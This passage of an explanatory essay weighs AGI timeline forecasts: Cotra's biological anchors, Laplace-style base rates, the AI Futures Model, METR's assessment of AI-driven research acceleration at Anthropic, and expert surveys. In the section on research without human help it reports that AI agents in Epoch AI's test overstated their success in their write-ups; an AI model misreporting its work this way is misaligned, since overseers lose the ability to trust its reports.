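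Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Computing power is easy to plot on a graph, but researchers' knowledge is much harder to measure, and we know almost nothing about how much computation AGI requires at each level of it. Moravec was right about computing power but still got the date wrong.

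On this view, the brain's computation shows how much one evolved design uses, but it is very weak evidence of how much an artificial one needs. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another, which lets it do some tasks with far less computation. Yudkowsky was confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses, though a designer who understood less might need vastly more.

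Yudkowsky also thought 2050 was too late, because researchers would probably find a better approach than deep learning before then. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander found this one of Yudkowsky's most persuasive points. AI had already moved from hand-written rules to searching through possible moves, then to statistics on large datasets, and then to deep learning.

Cotra's defenders replied that her method was better at setting a latest likely date for AI than at predicting when it would arrive. Epoch AI describes training one giant model with 2020 methods as an unusually brute-force route, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough upper bound, and AI would arrive sooner if someone found a cleverer route. Holden Karnofsky adds on his blog Cold Takes that some of her conclusions depend on fewer estimates. Models would probably match the brain in size within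 about a decade, and even some of the most extreme amounts of computation she considered would probably become affordable this century.

This is a good defence of the report, but it implies that Yudkowsky is partly right. If 2050 is roughly the latest date to expect, a forecaster's median should be earlier than 2050.

### How Cotra's inputs fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander compared the forecast with what had happened since. He concluded that Cotra had been right about most of the things her critics attacked. Progress came largely from computing power, and she was close on the price of computation and companies' willingness to pay for it. She made a smaller error in leaving out the growing length of training runs.

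Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated 200%, a tripling each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 a program needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, so the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability.

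Later research showed that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on the task. Researchers had already made the obvious improvements on the easy task of matching AlexNet, while leading systems still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The error may have been larger, because her assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year. The next table starts from GPT-3 in mid-2020 and gives the approximate year in which steady growth at each rate would reach each anchor. It ignores the limits Cotra placed on spending and other gains, and a shortage of chips could end the faster growth well before the later dates.

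| Anchor | At 2.5-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 2032 | 2025 |
| Network, feedback within 17 minutes | 2042 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2030 |
| Network, feedback within 12 days | 2048 | 2031 |
| Network, feedback within 32 years | 2054 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 2064 | 2037 |

At the slower growth rate, the lowest and highest anchors give dates decades apart. For the four anchors between them, the growth rate matters more than the choice of anchor. Changing the rate moves each date by 13 to 20 years, while the four dates at the slower rate span only 12. The anchor with the most weight gives a date close to Cotra's median at the slower rate and one 17 years earlier at the faster rate. Correcting only the algorithmic estimate would give about 2035. Alexander likewise found that removing all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the model's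 result. He also reports that John Crox got a date of 2030 for AGI by putting Epoch AI's growth figures into a later model of the same kind.

None of this tests the anchors, except perhaps the lowest. By the faster estimate, developers passed the lifetime anchor around 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. Alexander thinks the other anchors fit how far AI still seems to be from AGI, but that is an impression, and nobody will know how much computation AGI needs until someone builds it. For the same reason, it is too early to call Cotra's median wrong. AGI could still arrive in 2050 if it needs more computation than she thought, or if growth slows sharply.

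In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed another weakness, found by the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra assumed that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provide little evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

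Another reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input if her estimate of algorithmic progress had produced a startling date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because the study she used was the only suitable one at the time. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date originally. This shows how much the result depended on judgment, though not that social pressure influenced her.

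As for Yudkowsky, Alexander thinks no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and that progress has mostly been as smooth as Cotra expected. He thinks the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 changed the pace of progress but were not a revolution. That is debatable, since much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which Cotra's model did not measure. But Alexander accepts Yudkowsky's broader argument for an earlier date, that either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or researchers would find something better.

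The main error in these forecasts made AGI look further away than it otherwise would have. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges. Ranges would have put more probability on both early and late dates.

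### Laplace's rule

Base rates avoid the question of how AGI works. The simplest version comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. The same reasoning applies to a run of failures. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt also fails is

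(n + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction that failed.

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt to build AGI, there have been 70. The chance of failure next year is 71/72, and the chance of failure in both of the next two years is 71/72 × 72/73. Over ten years, the numbers in the middle cancel and leave 71/81. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. The cumulative chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097.

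The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. Davidson (2021) considered several starting dates in the Open Philanthropy report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. The table applies Laplace's rule to four of those dates.

| Count starts | Reason | Failed years by 2026 | Chance in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Industrial Revolution | 226 | 4% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 81 | 11% |
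| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 26 | 27% |

The argument for a late start has merit. If AGI was impossible without computers as powerful as a brain, failures in the 1960s are almost no evidence about the chance of success today.

A more serious flaw is that the rule makes early success look too likely. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, but ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

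### Davidson's more realistic starting point

Davidson kept the method but replaced the 50% chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success within the next k years is

k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years of research. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next ten years is then 10/379, or 2.6%. His preferred range for N was 100 to 1,000, which gives chances from 5.6% down to 0.9%.

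He chose these values by comparing AGI with other achievements. He thought the most relevant were ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggested a first-year chance below 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year, but he doubted they had much in common with AGI. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

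With this starting point, past failure matters much less. Seventy failed years reduce the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/72 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 under Davidson's central choice. Someone who always expected AGI to be hard should not be very surprised that it has taken this long, so they should not become much more pessimistic. The starting year also matters less. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raised Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

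### Counting research effort instead of years

Counting calendar years gives a year with a few dozen researchers the same weight as a year with many thousands, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by all AI researchers as one attempt. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the research workforce in the United States as a whole. More attempts therefore fit into each year, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

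He then counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as one attempt to build general intelligence. This gave a 15% chance of success by 2036, roughly the average of 11% if the largest run by then used $100 million of computation and 20% if it used $100 billion. Building a leading system already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which supports the higher estimate.

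Davidson combined the methods and allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100. A forecast like this is hard to prove wrong, since it is compatible with AGI arriving next year or not for centuries.

The greatest weakness of the base-rate forecast, as Davidson said, is that it leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term chances too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The omission is now more likely to make them too low, since agents often complete software tasks that take people a day. In 2023 Davidson published another model, which used effective compute, as Cotra's did, and had a median of 2043.

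### Why the chance is not one in a million

In 2021, a reader named Souf asked Alexander why the chance of AGI within 50 years should not be millionths of a percent. Souf called AGI an "extraordinary claim" that needed extraordinary support, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AGI might come soon. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that both sides have to defend a number, because Souf had no proof that AGI was impossible.

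Alexander called 50-50 "the stupidest possible prior" (a prior is the probability a person starts with before looking at detailed evidence). He would not use it for faster-than-light travel, which seems physically impossible, or for slower starships, which hardly anyone is working hard on. But AI was advancing quickly, with very able researchers and billions of dollars behind it, and he thought it would be strange if progress simply stopped.

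Even odds are a poor starting point, though, because the probability should depend on the deadline. Giving AGI a 50% chance by 2050 and also a 50% chance by 2100 implies that it has no chance of arriving in between. Laplace's rule and Davidson's version avoid this by spreading the probability over time. Applied to Souf's question in 2021, after 65 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives 43% for the following 50 years and Davidson's version gives 12%.

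Under Davidson's formula, a probability as low as Souf's would also require extreme pessimism about AI research. To give AGI a one in a million chance over those 50 years, someone would have to have believed in 1956 that reaching even odds would take about 50 million years of research. A millionth of a percent would require five billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. Someone might still defend such a number if they had a specific reason to think AGI is impossible, just as physics gives us reason to think faster-than-light travel is impossible. But human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, so the reason would have to be about machines.

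Base rates therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who is nearly certain, in either direction. They cannot settle whether the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 3% or 30%, because that depends on the starting assumptions and on evidence about AI itself, which base rates leave out. They do give some support to the second premise of the argument from distance, since Laplace's rule and Davidson's combined estimate both imply that AGI is more likely than not to be over 50 years away. But a sceptic who relies on them must also accept at least a few percent chance of AGI within about a decade, unless AGI looked exceptionally hard from the start.

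## Forecasting from the automation of AI research

METR's trend shows how fast AI improved while people did most of the research behind it. Many of the shortest timelines are based on the assumption that AI will soon do much of that research. AI research involves a lot of programming, which is what current models do best. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, systems could within a few years gain the abilities they still lack.

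Transformer describes how people who expect this think it will happen. AI first becomes good enough at programming and research to take over its own development. Within months it produces artificial training data and practice environments, and uses them to develop a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's. It can then master other fields with little data from people or the real world. Less than a year after AI takes over the research, it can transform the world.

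Patel thinks that once AI is very good at AI research, it will make as much progress in one year as it did in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He accepts that AI is still poor at most work, so pointing out that it can't run a shop does little to answer him. A better answer would be that AI cannot speed up AI research by much, or that faster research will not produce the missing abilities.

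### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed public forecast of this kind is the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project update every few months. It covers three milestones. The first, Automated Coder, is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The second is AGI, which Kokotajlo defines as matching top human experts, and the third is superintelligence.

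The model projects how effective compute will grow. To predict when Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters also need to know how much effective compute it requires. Nobody can measure that, so they choose a measure that rises as AI improves and guess what level it will have reached when Automated Coder arrives. The AI Futures Project used three such measures in its August 2026 update.

The oldest method uses METR's time horizon. In the spring Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecasters now think this method has serious weaknesses. It is unclear which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any does. They also disagree about how much the doublings will speed up as effective compute grows, which can change the forecast date enormously.

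Their favourite measure is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon but easier to connect with Automated Coder, because both concern how much a company's programming depends on AI.

The last measure is the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters assume growth will slow to five- to sevenfold a year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Revenue is an indirect sign of ability because it also depends on prices and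 on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

All three methods gave similar dates for Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo more confident in them. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters admit they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. One of them, Eli Lifland, saw the results of a simple version of the uplift method before setting his own uplift inputs.

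The dates also assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible and that no government slows them down. That makes them useful for deciding whether to regulate, because they describe what would happen without effective rules.

### Working through the uplift method

The simple version needs only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method subtracts 1 from the uplift to get the part that AI adds. It then assumes that this part doubles at a steady rate:

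months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is today's uplift, T is the uplift at Automated Coder and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were U = 2, T = 20 and D = 5. The part that AI adds must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The first row of the table shows this result, and each other row changes one input.

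| Inputs | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Target is 32 | 5.0 | 25 | Autumn 2028 |

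Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, adds only about four months to the forecast. Today's uplift and the doubling time matter more, especially if both change. With an uplift of 1.2 today and a doubling time of 10 months, Automated Coder would arrive in early 2032.

In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI speeds up its own development, and would lengthen if companies could no longer add computing power as quickly.

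### Why the inputs are soft

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. AI's contribution grew from 0.25 to 3 over that period, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The newer survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought the doubling time was longer.

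The two surveys used different methods. The 2025 figure is a median among staff chosen because they were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 2026 figure is a geometric mean. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

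People also misjudge how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that 16 experienced programmers had chosen from their own projects. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

That trial used models from early 2025. METR's newer study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR (2026) thinks this is probably too low. Some programmers who expected a lot of help from AI did not want to take part, or held back the tasks where they thought it would help most, because they might have had to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift.

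The AI Futures Project replies that a steady bias would not affect the doubling time, which is correct if staff always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion. But the exaggeration could grow as agents become cheaper and easier to use. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that people may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who counts those tasks as extra output will report a larger uplift every time agents improve.

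In October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that were the true coding uplift, Kokotajlo's other inputs would imply that Automated Coder arrives in February 2027. METR gives these polls very little weight because staff put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain does not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

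Code output is more objective but hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies that its researchers have become more than twice as productive. If researchers spent half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needed both in fixed proportion, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise would mean that AI had sped up the other work too, unless much of the extra code is of little use. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

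A better method is to ask people what they would give up. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This implies that 60 people with agents do about as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7. Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour was also 1.7. The trade was hypothetical, but researchers had to compare AI's help with something they value.

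### How AI 2027 has fared

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming, then its research, and builds superintelligence within a few years. The scenario contains enough dates and numbers for its authors to compare it with events. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

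The authors graded their own predictions, and for the August grade they dropped some older ones, so the apparent improvement since spring may come partly from how they graded. Naam's comparison is much less favorable, finding that the tasks OpenAI's agents could complete reliably in real work were far shorter than the scenario had projected.

*AI 2027* has been more accurate about technology than about politics. Its chapter on early 2026 was called "Coding Automation", which fits what happened. It predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind OpenBrain's, and its authors now measure a gap of about seven months. But it also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign of that. It had OpenBrain protecting itself against elite criminal hackers, which Anthropic and OpenAI cannot yet do. Its largest error was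 about how much attention the public would give AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the scenario, have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and about 2030 by the end of 2025. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, but by the start of 2026 his median for Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032. That spring, after METR's new data and the success of coding agents, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030. In August both medians moved slightly earlier again.

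A sceptic can fairly say that forecasts which move by a year and a half within a few months are not precise enough to plan around, and the forecasters largely agree. Lifland sets his dates later than the model's to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet, and doing so in 2025 improved his forecast. A third member of the project thought the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also gave a 20% chance that it would not arrive by 2035.

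### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining internal data and unreleased models and conducting about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

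The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company made about two years of progress in one year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, without AI's help the company would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

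The estimate may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. However, Mowshowitz points out that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking to confirm an existing belief.

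Readers cannot check the work, which is its greatest weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

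Anthropic's estimates rose through the autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true one was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic later published estimates of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

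### Research without human help

Most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from people using AI as an assistant. METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might soon change.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested this ability directly by asking models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their success in their write-ups.

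This is a demanding comparison, because the human technique was a published success and many human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match it. But to run AI research by itself, AI will have to make discoveries of this kind regularly.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test with less clearly defined goals. Researchers at Princeton and their colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of credit and six days. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work and firmly rejected both submissions. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them after trying them on poor data. When their own AI reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing direction, and both stopped with over half of the budget for AI use unspent. Two projects are a small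 sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding, because an assistant can double the speed of a research team without being able to replace it. They matter more for future progress, because as long as people have to choose the problems and recognise dead ends, the speed of research depends partly on how fast they can do that.

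### Whether the feedback loop would run away

Some people expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI without more chips. It would happen faster than one that depended on new factories, and would give governments less time to react.

Whether a feedback loop of this kind accelerates depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. For illustration, suppose AI software doubles in efficiency in six months. If each further doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the result is an explosion, with the first ten doublings taking 27 months in all. If each takes 25% longer because the remaining problems are harder, the first ten take nearly 17 years, and there is no explosion even though AI is helping with the research.

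In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo disagree about which case is more likely. Erdil gives an explosion a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo also said companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. In August his inputs had put even Automated Coder in 2028, so he has evidently shortened his timeline again. He expects the faster research to remove weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for such confidence, and doubts that AI could keep finding enough better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data.

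#### Scarce chips

AI researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company replaces a thousand human researchers with a million AI ones but has no more chips, each researcher can run far fewer experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) adds that some breakthroughs, including the transformer, only show their benefits at large scale. A researcher with few chips might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

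Better researchers can partly make up for limited computation by choosing their experiments well. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computation for experiments or training would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about such limits several times during the assessment and was not confident. Anthropic also keeps buying chips, so we can learn little from its experience about how far a company could get without new ones.

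In August, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts somewhat more cautious by accounting for the need to train a new AI model before better methods can take effect. This change made the fastest intelligence explosions less likely.

#### Harder problems

Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that each improvement in AI will therefore speed up research by less than the one before, and that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion summarises a similar argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more than the last and new ideas in AI are probably becoming harder to find.

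METR's November report weakens part of Naam's case. He wrote in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress, and the report provided one. METR also did not see strong diminishing returns. But AI could double the pace of research once before the research runs into harder problems, so METR's finding does not show that the feedback loop can sustain itself.

Patel is hopeful because he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has made sudden progress, where great persistence uncovers many results that people had missed. This is a good reason to expect a burst of discoveries, but weaker evidence that the burst would last, since the missed results will eventually run out.

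#### Research that is hard to check

If AI learns best when a computer can check its answers, it may struggle with research whose value takes years to become clear. Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a reliable score also applies here. Patel answers that AI research already has good scores, such as whether a change to the training method lowers pretraining loss.

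He also replies to the worry that AI will run short of good training data. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Machine learning researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI to learn to do it too. Lifland is less sure, and sets his forecast for Automated Coder a little later in case data holds progress back.

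Epoch AI's test is a problem for Patel's argument. The agents could measure whether their training techniques worked, but still found only a small part of the available improvement. An AI with a reliable score can recognise a good idea after trying it, but the score doesn't help it choose which ideas are worth trying. There is some evidence that AI is getting better at making that choice. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

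Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much sooner than he expected in early 2025, when he thought remote work alone would take about 30 years to automate. His position only partly supports the second premise of the argument from distance. Someone who agrees with him can say that AGI will probably take more than ten years, but must also accept a 10% to 20% chance that AI surpasses every human expert within about three years.

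## Surveys of experts and the record of past predictions

Erdil and Kokotajlo have studied much the same evidence, but their predicted dates for AI overtaking people are more than ten years apart. To avoid relying on one forecaster, people often ask a large group and quote the median answer. But a claim such as "experts expect AGI around 2050" means little unless readers know who the experts were and what question they answered.

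### What groups of people predict

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

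Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 reduces these figures to about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

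The panelists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a system first meets the definition. Such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report after readers found that it had misdescribed one, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a median about 17 years earlier than that of the panel's experts. About 1,800 people had answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* by 15 March 2026, and their median was September 2032. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, one system must have expert knowledge in various fields, pass a two-hour test in which a person tries to expose it as a machine, and have robotic skills. Forecasting AI Futures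 gives assembling a model Ferrari as an example of those skills. This milestone is easier than the panel's in one respect, since the system need not do anyone's whole job. But a system that did every office job perfectly would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car. Nobody can say how much of the gap between the medians comes from the different milestones and how much from the different forecasters.

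The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a poll in March 2025 in which 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents were academics. Sceptics often cite this result, and it supports the first premise of the argument from distance. But it provides little evidence about the second, because the AAAI did not ask when respondents expected AGI. Someone can believe that AGI needs new ideas and also expect those ideas soon, as Hassabis does.

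In August 2026 Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with those of the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part, and the public's figure was 44% in a September survey. One such discovery is a much lower bar than AGI, since a system could make it in chemistry and still be unable to run a café.

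Anthropic staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each group thought existing AI could design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the ability, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never acquire it, compared with at most 2% of staff. Even so, the median American's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, up from 2.2% in 2025, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. The median for staff was 17.1%.

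### How the forecasts have moved

The table compares earlier and later forecasts by Metaculus users and by three people who made dated statements in 2026.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | July 2031 (start of 2025), then November 2033 (a year later) | September 2032 (March 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI in three to five years (early 2025) | AGI in 2028 or 2029 (October 2026) |
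| Paul Christiano | Transformative AI in one to four years is consistent with trends (March 2026) | A one in three chance of superintelligence within a year (November 2026) |
| Ege Erdil | AI can do all remote work around 2045 (spring 2025) | Full automation in 2040 (November 2026) |

Hassabis has changed his forecast the least. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports an early estimate from him that works out to 2028 to 2030. In May 2026 he said 2029 or 2030, according to NDTV, and by October he had moved that a year earlier. His forecast can soon be checked, because those dates are now only a few years away.

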